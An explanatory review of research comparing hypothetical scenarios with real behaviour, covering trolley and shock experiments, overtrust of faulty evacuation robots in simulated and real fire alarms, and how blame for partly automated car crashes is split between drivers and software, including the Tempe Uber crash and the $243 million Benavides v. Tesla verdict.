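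The critics who raised this objection had run a similar experiment with meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five. In Britain, 91 percent said they would click, but 80 percent did. In China, 73 percent said they would, but 49 percent did. People overstated their willingness to act, whereas in the mouse experiment they had understated it.

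The same critics also compared two ways of saving the five meals, by clicking a switch or by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. Participants more often judged the switch acceptable, as they usually do in such studies, but the number who used each method did not clearly differ. Participants' moral judgments were still related to what they did, so such judgments might help predict who acts, even if they fail to predict how a change in the situation affects behaviour.

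In their reply, the mouse researchers argued that the orphanage study concerned a different kind of harm. Its participants took meals away from children on another continent, the experiment itself had provided those meals, and the effects came weeks later. The mice were in the room and about to feel pain. The researchers had no new data on moral judgments, but they suggested joint research on both actions and judgments. They agreed that answers to imaginary dilemmas are worth studying even if those answers do not predict behaviour, partly because people use them to judge each other's character.

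Another objection was statistical. Bostyn and colleagues had found a clear link between the score and the readers' answers, but not between the score and real behaviour. Both estimates are uncertain, so this does not establish that the two links differ. Two critics tested the difference directly and found that it could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers conceded the point but noted that their experiment was too small for this test, with less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

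Other critics noticed that the students had rated both the consequentialist and the deontological option in each imaginary dilemma. They subtracted one rating from the other and found weak evidence that the difference did predict who pressed the button. The researchers replied that subtraction loses information, because someone who approves of both options gets the same score as someone who approves of neither. They added that a small link would hardly change their conclusion. This second point is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a particular person will do, but the experiment cannot support the stronger claim that the answers are unrelated to behaviour.

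These critics also questioned whether trolley problems should be judged by how well they predict individuals' behavior. In their view, the problems are most useful for showing how the same mind responds to different cases, much as a visual illusion shows how sight works without measuring anyone's eyesight. Most scenario studies about AI also aim to find out what changes people's answers, rather than to predict what each person will do.

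### Shocks to human volunteers

Bostyn and another group of colleagues later replaced the mice with people and made the shocks real. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants in two studies faced three people who were working with the researchers. Two of the three were about to receive a painful but safe electric shock, and the participant could redirect it to the third.

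Bostyn describes the procedure for general readers in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants answered a set of imaginary dilemmas two weeks before coming to the laboratory. To redirect the shock, they walked up to the third person, looked them in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder. Bostyn and Gouwy's team also varied participants' physical distance from the potential victims and the victims' gender. Neither had a clear effect on participants' choices.

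The imaginary dilemmas predicted real choices this time, though not strongly. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes the link as moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in his essay. Either description fits better with the critics' view that the mouse experiment could not rule out a small link than with the original claim that imaginary dilemmas have little predictive value. The new study also had about four times as many participants as the group that faced the mice, which made a weak link easier to detect.

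After participants watched the shocks, the researchers gave them the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision "told us nothing" about the second.

Two thirds of participants repeated their first decision, but that can happen even if the first decision doesn't predict the second, as long as most people prefer the same option. Suppose 80 of every 100 participants redirect the shock each time, whatever they did before. Then 64 will redirect it twice, 4 will refuse twice and 32 will switch, so about two thirds will repeat their first decision.

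If a person's decision does not predict the one they make shortly afterward, a questionnaire from two weeks earlier is unlikely to do better. Participants still had reasons for their choices. By the second round, one or two of the people in front of them had already been hurt, and many participants thought it fair that someone else should take a turn. Others gave reasons that trolley problems usually leave out. One felt that the pair could at least comfort each other, while another did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate.

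*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) reports a similar result with money. Its 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier. They now faced a version in which other participants could lose one-dollar bonuses instead of their lives. People who had consistently chosen the smaller loss of life were 13 percentage points more likely to consistently choose the smaller loss of money. As in the mouse experiment, personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism helped to explain the hypothetical choices but mostly did not explain the real ones. A dollar is a small stake, but after at least four years, the link is unlikely to come from people remembering their earlier answers and trying to be consistent.

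*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence on predicting behaviour "rather mixed" and attributes this partly to measurement. Many studies compare a single answer with a single act, and either can depend on a passing mood or a misread sentence. A person's general tendency may show up only over many decisions. Dickinson's participants made 15 choices each, which may be one reason the link was detectable.

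### Judging a car's choice and making one's own

People in the shock experiments decided what to do themselves, while visitors to the Moral Machine said what a car should do. Someone who reads about a real crash is also judging from a distance, so Moral Machine answers could match that person's opinion well even if the same person would be poor at predicting their own behaviour in an emergency. One commentary on the mouse experiment argued more generally that very few people ever face a moral dilemma, but almost everyone judges those who do.

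Some of what influenced participants in the laboratory does not apply when people judge a machine. A participant who refused to choose a victim was avoiding personal responsibility, but nobody reading about a driverless car has to hurt a stranger themselves. Adding the 18-point gap from the mouse experiment to the share of people who want cars to minimise deaths would therefore be a mistake.

But judgments can also change when the harm is real. In an earlier experiment, the critics who ran the orphanage study asked people to judge a decision that would cost quiz contestants their winnings. People judged it differently when the contestants and the money were real than when they were imaginary. The experiment involved small sums and no machine, so it doesn't show how much, or in which direction, opinions about a self-driving car would shift after a death. To test that fairly, researchers would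 need to ask people to judge a real choice by a machine and compare their answers with judgments of the same choice in a vignette.

Until someone runs that test, the safest results to rely on are those that hold across survey formats. Saving more people rather than fewer is the only preference that beat equal treatment in both the three-option survey and the sliders. The preference for women disappeared when people could ask for equality, and the preference for the young depended on how people could express it. A manufacturer could reasonably expect the public to accept a car that tries to save the most lives, but could not reasonably infer from the Moral Machine that people want the car to take age into account.

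The reactions to repeated shocks suggest another limit. Moral Machine visitors judged each accident in isolation, while the public will judge each real crash knowing about earlier ones. If a company's cars had already harmed several pedestrians to protect passengers, people might object to the next such decision even if they had approved of the rule in a survey. This is plausible because some participants changed their minds between the first and second shock, though they were deciding about people in front of them, not a company's policy.

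The shock experiments are more directly relevant to people who must act when an AI system fails, such as a driver who has to take over from a car just before a collision. Asking drivers beforehand what they would do might reveal which outcome most of them would try to achieve, but it would poorly predict which individual drivers would swerve.

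## Following a faulty robot during a fire alarm

People sometimes have only seconds to decide whether to trust a machine again after it makes a mistake. Overlapping teams of American researchers have studied this decision with robots that guide people out of buildings during a fire. Most people abandoned a robot that had led them on a detour when they saw the scenario on a screen, but everyone followed such a robot in a real hallway full of artificial smoke.

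### Mazes and offices on a screen

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them, then had to find their way out of a virtual maze. Some robots went straight to the exit. Others wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Participants did not know that each robot would perform the same way in both rounds.

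In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus each round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the first round, 85 percent chose the robot. Reported trust fell by 53 percent among the 60 people whose robot then did badly, yet 42 of them chose it again. Nearly half of those 42 did not say they trusted it, and the most common reason they gave for using it was curiosity.

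Robinette and colleagues concluded that a small bonus did not simulate danger well. In the second experiment, they asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and replaced the bonus with a 60-second countdown that participants had to beat to "survive". Only 70 percent chose the robot at first, and many participants said they were unwilling to trust a machine with their survival. About half of the 60 people who had a bad first round then stopped using the robot, compared with one in 30 after a good round. This time, people's reported trust closely matched their choices.

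The article appeared in 2017, but Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had already described the loss of trust in a technical report with almost the same title, before the team ran its experiment in a smoke-filled hallway.

A third screen study came closest to what the team later staged. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot lead participants through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. During the alarm, 71 percent of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route followed it, compared with 24 percent of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour.

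Participants who had lost trust in the robot regained it easily. When a speech bubble above the robot showed an apology, a promise to do better or the words "This exit is closer" during the alarm, about as many people followed it as followed a robot that had not taken the detour. An apology or promise straight after the detour had no clear effect.

Participants in these studies made choices instead of predicting them, so none were vignette studies. But the fire was imaginary, and nothing happened to anyone who failed to escape. Robinette and colleagues concluded from this and earlier work with more than 1,000 participants that most people will follow an emergency robot until it makes a mistake, but most will not follow it in an emergency after that.

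### Smoke in a real building

The team then tried the experiment with a real robot. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

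The volunteers completed a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through had exit signs.

The main comparison, in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), involved 26 people, half of whom the robot had guided badly a few minutes earlier. All 26 followed it when the fire alarm went off. Robinette said afterwards that the team had expected people to ignore a robot that had proved untrustworthy.

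| Experiment | Used the robot after good guidance | Used the robot after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Maze as an emergency | 29 of 30 | About half of 60 |
| Office on a screen | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Gizmodo reports that two of the six volunteers squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six, including the four who had followed the robot's directions or waited beside it, said later that they would not trust it again.

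The screen study of the office greatly overstated how much a robot's mistake would deter people from following it. On the screen, a detour on the way to the meeting room cut the share of people who followed the robot by 47 percentage points, but a similar mistake in the building experiment made no visible difference. The screen study also underestimated how many people would follow a robot that had made no mistake.

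The maze result may still be right, because the robot there failed to get people out of one emergency before they faced another. The volunteers in the building saw the robot fail at an ordinary errand and went through only one alarm. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, these volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The six people in the dark-room test gave survey answers consistent with the maze result, but their behavior in a second emergency was not tested.

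Although the researchers considered the maze with a cash bonus flawed, its result was closer to the building result than the emergency version's was. This could be a coincidence, since people are less likely to follow a robot out of curiosity when there is smoke.

### Why people followed it

The small sample alone cannot explain the result. If only 24 percent of people would follow a robot after a detour, the chance of 13 out of 13 doing so would be about one in 100 million. But if the true figure were 80 percent, the same result would occur about once in 18 attempts. So the robot's mistake could have deterred one person in five without the experiment detecting it.

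Students may also be more obliging towards researchers than online workers are. But a larger experiment makes it less likely that the 2016 volunteers were unusually willing to follow a robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting participants and had robots offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Across various conditions, 95 percent of the 112 participants followed the robot. This figure doesn't measure how much a robot's earlier mistake affects people's willingness to follow it.

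The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. An explanation based on time pressure alone does not fit the maze results, because people with a countdown to "death" were quicker to drop a bad robot than people with a shrinking bonus. Real smoke may affect people differently. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that the fight-or-flight response strongly influences evacuees' decisions but starts only when people believe they may be in danger.

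It is unclear how many of the volunteers believed the fire was real. They knew they were in an experiment, and Wagner warns that word of a fake emergency can spread quickly at a university. The two people who stood next to the robot until someone fetched them did not act as if the building were on fire. Anyone who thought the alarm was fake would have seen no danger in following the robot. But the online participants knew there was no fire, and most of them still abandoned the robot after a detour. Disbelief could therefore explain the volunteers' behavior only in combination with something else, such as a wish to do what the experimenters seemed to want.

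The experimenters may have encouraged volunteers to follow the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they told volunteers they were also testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room, so a volunteer could reasonably have thought that following it was part of the task. In the screen version of the office, participants read in the message about the fire that they could take any path and that their pay did not depend on their choice, which in effect gave them permission to ignore the robot.

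Two other differences made the robot's advice more attractive in the building. The smoke filled the hallway that led back to the entrance, so an exit at the back may have looked safer. Gizmodo similarly says that people may have assumed the robot was sending them away from the fire. Just before the alarm, the screen participants also had to say whether the robot had guided them well, which reminded them of the detour, while the volunteers in the building had an unrelated magazine article to distract them.

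A robot standing in a hallway may also be harder to ignore than a picture of one. Robinette and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which people did odd things that a robot in the same room asked them to do, in one case even after the robot had made errors. Wagner reports that people understood directions about equally well from a virtual robot, a filmed one and a physical one. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because people can understand a direction and still decide not to obey it.

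### The same evacuation in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers recreate a building and a task without a physical robot. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a 2025 preprint, did this for an earlier physical evacuation experiment, using a preregistered plan. In both versions, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of a familiar one nearby.

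*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that results from the virtual and physical evacuations closely matched on exit choice, evacuation time and trust in the robot. This is the closest such match so far. But the physical evacuation was also staged, so both versions could differ from a real fire in the same way.

The researchers' summary of the procedure mentions no mistake by the robot before the alarm. If the robot made none, their result helps explain why only 71 percent of people followed a reliable robot on a screen, while nearly everyone followed one in a building. The result does not explain the much larger gap between screen and building for a robot that had already failed.

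Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe a virtual-reality experiment in which a robot makes two obvious navigation errors while showing participants around a university building. The robot also encourages participants to explore on their own and explains that they can leave by any visible exit, so they should not feel obliged to follow it. Then a gunman opens fire, and the robot tries to lead them towards the danger and away from exits that other people are using to escape.

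Holbrook and colleagues give no figures, but they write that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in physical experiments. If the figures support this, an implied duty to follow becomes a weaker explanation. Physical presence remains a possible explanation, because participants met a real robot in the laboratory before they put on the headset.

Other evacuation research gives some support to the idea that immersion matters. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* reviews a hotel evacuation study that used an ordinary screen, where people's choices matched real ones in only some situations. It also reviews a headset study whose results were close to those of field experiments. But immersion does not remove every difference. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, bystanders who left or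 stayed influenced participants in the same direction in both the real and virtual settings, but people responded less to the virtual alarm.

Immersion cannot be the full explanation, because the robot's mistakes had a much smaller effect in a later experiment that Wagner describes, which used remote participants. When a robot offered to lead people all the way to the exit, 75 percent followed it if it had made no mistake and 60 percent if it had. That drop was 15 points, compared with 47 in the earlier office study. When robots instead directed people from fixed positions, only 27 percent followed their directions if the robots had made no mistake and 19 percent if they had. Task details can evidently change the result a great deal even without a headset.

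The same experiment suggests that the 2016 result may not apply to a crowded building. When participants saw a crowd running the other way, 45 percent followed a robot that had made no mistake, and fewer than 12 percent followed one that had. The 2016 volunteers met the robot individually, with no crowd to follow.

Researchers still use simulations for these questions. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) studies how people get past a group of four robots while escaping from a virtual hotel. To find out how far to trust such results, researchers would need to run the same evacuation on a screen, in a headset and in the actual building. They would randomly assign participants from the same population to the three versions, with identical instructions and smoke in the same hallway. In each version, the robot would first make a mistake with half of the participants.

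If people then followed the faulty robot in the headset and the building but not on the screen, immersion would be the likely cause. If they followed it only in the building, physical presence would be more likely. If they followed it in all three, the original screen study probably failed because its task was different. A second screen group, given the old message that any path would do, could test one of the task differences.

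Such an experiment would need about 75 people per group, rather than 13, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 95 to 80 percent. The two groups in the building would then require 150 volunteers, not many more than the 112 in the experiment by Nayyar and colleagues.

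## Who is blamed when a driver and driving software both fail

Many cars can now steer and brake themselves while a driver watches the road, ready to take over. If the software misses a pedestrian and the driver fails to step in, people can blame either or both. In several experiments, participants who read about such crashes blamed the driver more than the software. In 2025, a Miami jury likewise assigned 67 percent of the fault for a fatal Tesla crash to the driver and 33 percent to the company. But it also ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, an amount nobody could have predicted from the experiments.

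### Cars with two drivers

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) reports five vignette studies that Awad and Levine ran with several of the Moral Machine researchers. Most of the stories involve a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can override it. Either driver can be a human or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and a human monitors it.

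In one type of story, both drivers make a mistake. The main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, and the second driver fails to swerve into the next lane, where nobody would have been hurt. The pedestrian dies. In the other type, only the second driver makes a mistake, by swerving off the main driver's safe course into the pedestrian. Participants separately rated how blameworthy each driver was on a 100-point scale, so they could give both drivers 90.

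When only one driver made a mistake, readers blamed that driver far more than the other, by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. Whether that driver was a human or a machine made little difference. When both made a mistake, readers blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine.

In the first study, readers gave a machine that drove into a pedestrian 57 points of blame when a human was monitoring it and 68 when another machine was, although it did exactly the same thing in both stories. They apparently blamed the machine less when a person could have prevented the death.

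The gap between human and machine was smaller in later studies. Awad and Levine rewrote the double-failure story as a realistic news article and showed it to 375 online workers, who gave the human 11 points more blame. When they showed the same article to 2,000 people chosen to match the American population, the gap fell to 2.6 points. The difference in readers probably explains the drop. The online workers in the earlier studies had a median age of about 33, compared with 49 in the national sample. Juries probably look more like the national sample, so 2.6 points is the better starting point for predicting a verdict.

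Awad and Levine predicted that jurors would be biased towards clearing the manufacturer when the driver and the software both fail. They expected this to leave carmakers with too little reason to improve their designs, and concluded that federal safety rules might have to provide that incentive instead.

### Experiments that found more blame for the machine

Experiments led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2021, seem to contradict these results, even though they also concerned cars in which a person supervises the software. The Society for Risk Analysis reports in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* that participants assigned more blame when the automation caused a crash than when the driver did, and that they blamed the manufacturer as well as the software. Participants also thought that the victim of an automation error should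 receive more compensation.

Either the driver or the software was solely responsible for each crash in Liu's study, so participants did not have to weigh two failures against each other. The wording may also have influenced them. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that the stories attributed the software's crash to a "malfunction" and the driver's to "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a defective product, while most drivers have briefly lost concentration themselves.

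Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the same events for human and automated drivers. They asked 206 people in Britain to imagine riding in a car during six traffic incidents, such as a child running out from between parked cars. Half were told an automated system was driving, and the other half were told an experienced human was. The descriptions gave both drivers an "impeccable safety record".

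In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the automated system more than the human. In the sixth, where people stepped out from behind a stopped bus, participants blamed the human more. Across the incidents, participants gave the automated system extra blame only if there was a collision, not if the car narrowly avoided one.

The researchers suspected that people expect a computer to react faster than a human, but expect a human to be better at guessing what others will do, such as when passengers getting off a bus may cross the road. To test this, they gave another 200 people stories with stronger or weaker warning signs. In the stronger version, a pedestrian faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the weaker version, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. Participants blamed the human more when the warning was strong and the automated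 system more when it was weak, although the effect was small.

The Cardiff automated car had no human driver to share the blame. Awad and Levine also found that machines get more blame when they drive alone. In their stories where both the human and the machine failed, the machine got 60 points when a human was monitoring it. A fully automated car that made the same fatal error got 76. The two studies' findings therefore agree more than their headline results suggest.

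In *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine or military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

This result could reflect the roles in the stories, since a person who monitors a machine has a duty to correct its mistakes and a person working independently does not. But that duty cannot fully explain the extra blame for humans in the two-driver cars, because humans also received extra blame when they were driving and the machine was monitoring. The studies by Meier and colleagues were also small, averaging about 200 people each, and could easily have missed a difference as small as the 2.6 points in the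 American national sample.

| Study | Human and machine in the stories | Who made a mistake | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine | Shared one car | Both | The human, by 2.6 to 17.5 points |
| Liu's experiments | Shared one car | One or the other | The machine and its maker |
| Zhang and colleagues | Drove separate cars | Unclear, with other people involved | The machine in five of six incidents |
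| Meier and colleagues | Acted independently | Varied | Whoever broke a norm |

TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants in an experiment put most of the blame on the supervising driver, although they recognised that relying on automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. The Delft researchers call this mismatch a culpability gap. People are poor at staying alert when they have nothing to do, so the carmaker has some responsibility for giving them the job of supervising the automation.

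### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street, away from any crossing. The car's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, but the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed to brake, but Uber had disabled the emergency braking system and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down just before the collision.

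In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, without explaining her reasoning in detail. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault between the company and the driver.

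Awad and Levine cite the Tempe crash and a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016 as signs that their findings hold outside the survey. In both cases, press coverage focused on the driver's negligence. The 2016 crash is weak support, because it happened before they collected any data and they got the idea partly from it. The Tempe crash is a better test, because they had finished their first three studies by September 2017, six months before Herzberg died.

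Still, the outcome in court may have had little to do with blaming people more than machines. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which may be easier against a driver filmed looking away than against a company where many people contributed to the decision about the brakes. A prosecutor who thought Uber was more to blame than Vasquez could still have charged only her.

Psychologists later wrote a vignette based on the crash and tested it in two experiments, with 310 and 260 American online workers. In the vignette, Kate, a test driver with a good record, is looking at her phone when her company's self-driving car kills a pedestrian crossing illegally. In the version closest to the real events, the company requires drivers to watch the road at all times.

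| Readers' judgment when drivers had to watch the road | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's responsibility, out of 100 | 74 | 60 |
| Company's responsibility, out of 100 | 52 | 59 |
| Driver should be criminally responsible | 56% | 58% |
| Chief executive should be criminally responsible | 33% | 55% |

In the first experiment, readers blamed the driver more than the company, which matched the real outcome. In the second, which used slightly different wording and a different starting position for the rating slider, readers blamed the two almost equally. More than half of these readers wanted to hold the chief executive criminally responsible, but no Uber executive was charged over the crash. The readers also had less reason than the prosecutor to blame the company, because the vignette didn't mention the disabled brakes.

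In another version, the company had said nobody needed to watch the road. Readers still gave Kate 61 points in the first experiment and 50 in the second, not clearly less than they gave the company. A driver who relied on such an assurance therefore couldn't count on the public to blame only the manufacturer.

These experiments took place after the crash, so they could not predict the reaction to it. Some participants had probably read about Vasquez and her phone and may have repeated what they remembered from the news.

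### Three Tesla verdicts

Civil trials resemble a blame scale more than criminal trials do, because jurors may have to divide fault in percentages. Tesla won the first two American trials over Autopilot crashes, both in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by a driver whose Model S had swerved into a kerb. According to Carrier Management (2023), the jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers about the system and that distraction was to blame.

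The second case, in Riverside, was the first US trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Reuters, *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash*, 2023). Tesla's lawyers argued that human error caused the crash. TechYes (2023) reports that the jury sided with the company 9 to 3, the smallest majority that can decide a civil case in California.

Both results fit the prediction that jurors would clear the manufacturer. But the juries did not find the software defective, so they had no fault of Tesla's to weigh against the driver's. The verdicts therefore do not show how the jurors would have divided the blame if they had thought both the driver and the software had failed.

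A Florida jury had to divide the blame for a real crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing near the Tahoe.

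The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in Miami in 2025. The jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the jury awarded $129 million in compensation, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33 percent share was about $42.6 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought its total to about $243 million. McGee paid nothing under the verdict because, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains, he had already settled separately.

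In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

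### How well the verdict matches the vignettes

The jury blamed the driver more, as Awad and Levine would have predicted, but the difference was much larger than in their studies. In the second study, the human received about 71 points of blame and the machine 54, averaged over the two kinds of shared car. Converted to shares of fault, the split is 57 to 43, compared with only 51 to 49 in the national sample. This conversion is rough because readers could blame both drivers heavily, while jurors' percentages had to add up to 100.

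McGee's behaviour could explain the larger difference. The human in the vignettes fails to swerve, and readers aren't told why. The jurors knew that McGee was speeding and reaching for his phone, which gave them much more reason to blame him.

We therefore can't tell from the verdict whether people judge humans more harshly than machines. Jurors could also have reached the 67 to 33 split by following the rule that Meier and colleagues found, which is to blame whoever broke the more important norms. The experimenters could separate these explanations by replacing the human with a second machine that made the same mistake, but there is no such comparison for the Key Largo crash.

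Another difference from the vignettes is that the jury divided fault between McGee and Tesla rather than between McGee and Autopilot, but this seems less important. In the vignette studies, participants who rated the car and those who rated the company that made it assigned similar amounts of blame. This suggests that naming Tesla rather than Autopilot on the verdict form did not greatly affect the result, at least when the alternative is a human driver. Some caution is needed because when Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors could no longer blame the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

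The jurors also had far more information than survey participants. Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* reports that the trial lasted three weeks. According to Marquette Law School, the plaintiffs' main arguments about the car's design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for and did too little to check that they were paying attention. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do. The judge allowed evidence of other Autopilot crashes, which Tesla had tried to keep out of the trial, according to Hanson Bridgett.

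Readers of a two-driver vignette judge a few seconds in which neither driver swerves, while the Miami jurors also judged decisions that Tesla had made over several years. If a vignette described those decisions, readers might well blame the company more, but the existing experiments don't show how much more. Awad and Levine acknowledge that people judge real crashes with more context, including emotional details and other people's opinions. They think their results may still apply to real crashes, because participants judged somebody else's actions rather than predicting their own.

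### Why a jury can blame the driver more and still punish the company

Any defendant assigned 33 percent of a $129 million loss would owe the $42.6 million part of the award. The other $200 million, more than four fifths of the total, required a separate decision.

According to Hanson Bridgett, the jury could award punitive damages only if it found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct meant that Tesla knew its conduct was wrong and likely to hurt someone but went ahead anyway. Gross negligence meant conscious disregard for people's safety. The judge told jurors to set an amount that would punish Tesla, based on how much it knew about the danger, how badly it behaved and how much money it had.

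A blame scale from 0 to 100 doesn't measure any of these considerations. A juror can think that McGee caused most of the harm and also that Tesla knew drivers would behave like him. The defendant's wealth matters too. Hanson Bridgett puts Tesla's value at about $1 trillion, so the punitive award was about 0.02 percent of it, equivalent to $20 for a person with $100,000.

Some of the jury's anger may have had little to do with driving software. Marquette Law School mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. After the verdict, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations because an independent researcher had recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. We can't tell from the verdict how much the suggestions of deleted data influenced the jurors. Andrews and DeSanto (2026) note in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus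 Curiae Supporting Defendant-Appellant and Reversal* that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability, so we also can't tell which conduct the jurors meant to punish.

The award is hard to reconcile with the prediction that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers. It looks more like the results of Liu's experiments, in which participants reacted strongly to automation errors and wanted the victims to receive more money. But that comparison is also loose, because Liu's participants were thinking about compensation, while a jury can order punitive damages even against a carmaker whose product has no software. To know whether the automation raised the award, researchers would need a similar verdict about an ordinary car defect, with comparable evidence that the company had known of the danger.

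The appeal could change the amount awarded without changing what the jury thought. Andrews and DeSanto, who wrote in support of Tesla, argue that Florida law does not allow punitive damages when a carmaker meets industry standards, tries to reduce the risks and bears less fault than someone else. They cite a 2025 Florida appeals court ruling that rejected such damages in another Autopilot case. If the court hearing the appeal disagrees, they want it to limit the punitive award to the amount of compensation. Three states have asked for a limit of three times that amount if the court does not throw out the verdict entirely.

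| Possible result, if Tesla's share of the compensation stands | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $43 million |

The original $243 million award is the benchmark for testing how well vignettes predict jurors' reactions. A carmaker or insurer estimating costs should use the amount that remains after the appeal, which depends on Florida law and the Constitution as well as on public opinion.

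### Which crashes reach a jury

The verdict tarnished what Insurance Journal (2025) calls Tesla's "near-perfect record in court", but only a handful of crash cases had gone to trial. Tesla had settled several others on confidential terms. Two wins and one loss are therefore weak evidence of how jurors would react to a typical Autopilot crash.

Cases are more likely to go to trial when the result is hard to foresee or one side has badly misjudged its chances, so those that do are not a random selection. If a family and a carmaker both expect a jury to award $50 million, they can settle near that figure and avoid the cost of a trial. They are unlikely to settle if the family expects $100 million and the company expects to pay nothing. In *Benavides*, Tesla may have badly misjudged its chances, since it had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to a Reuters headline listed in Horvitz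 & Levy's *Tesla Ordered to Pay $243 Million in Fatal Autopilot Lawsuit*.

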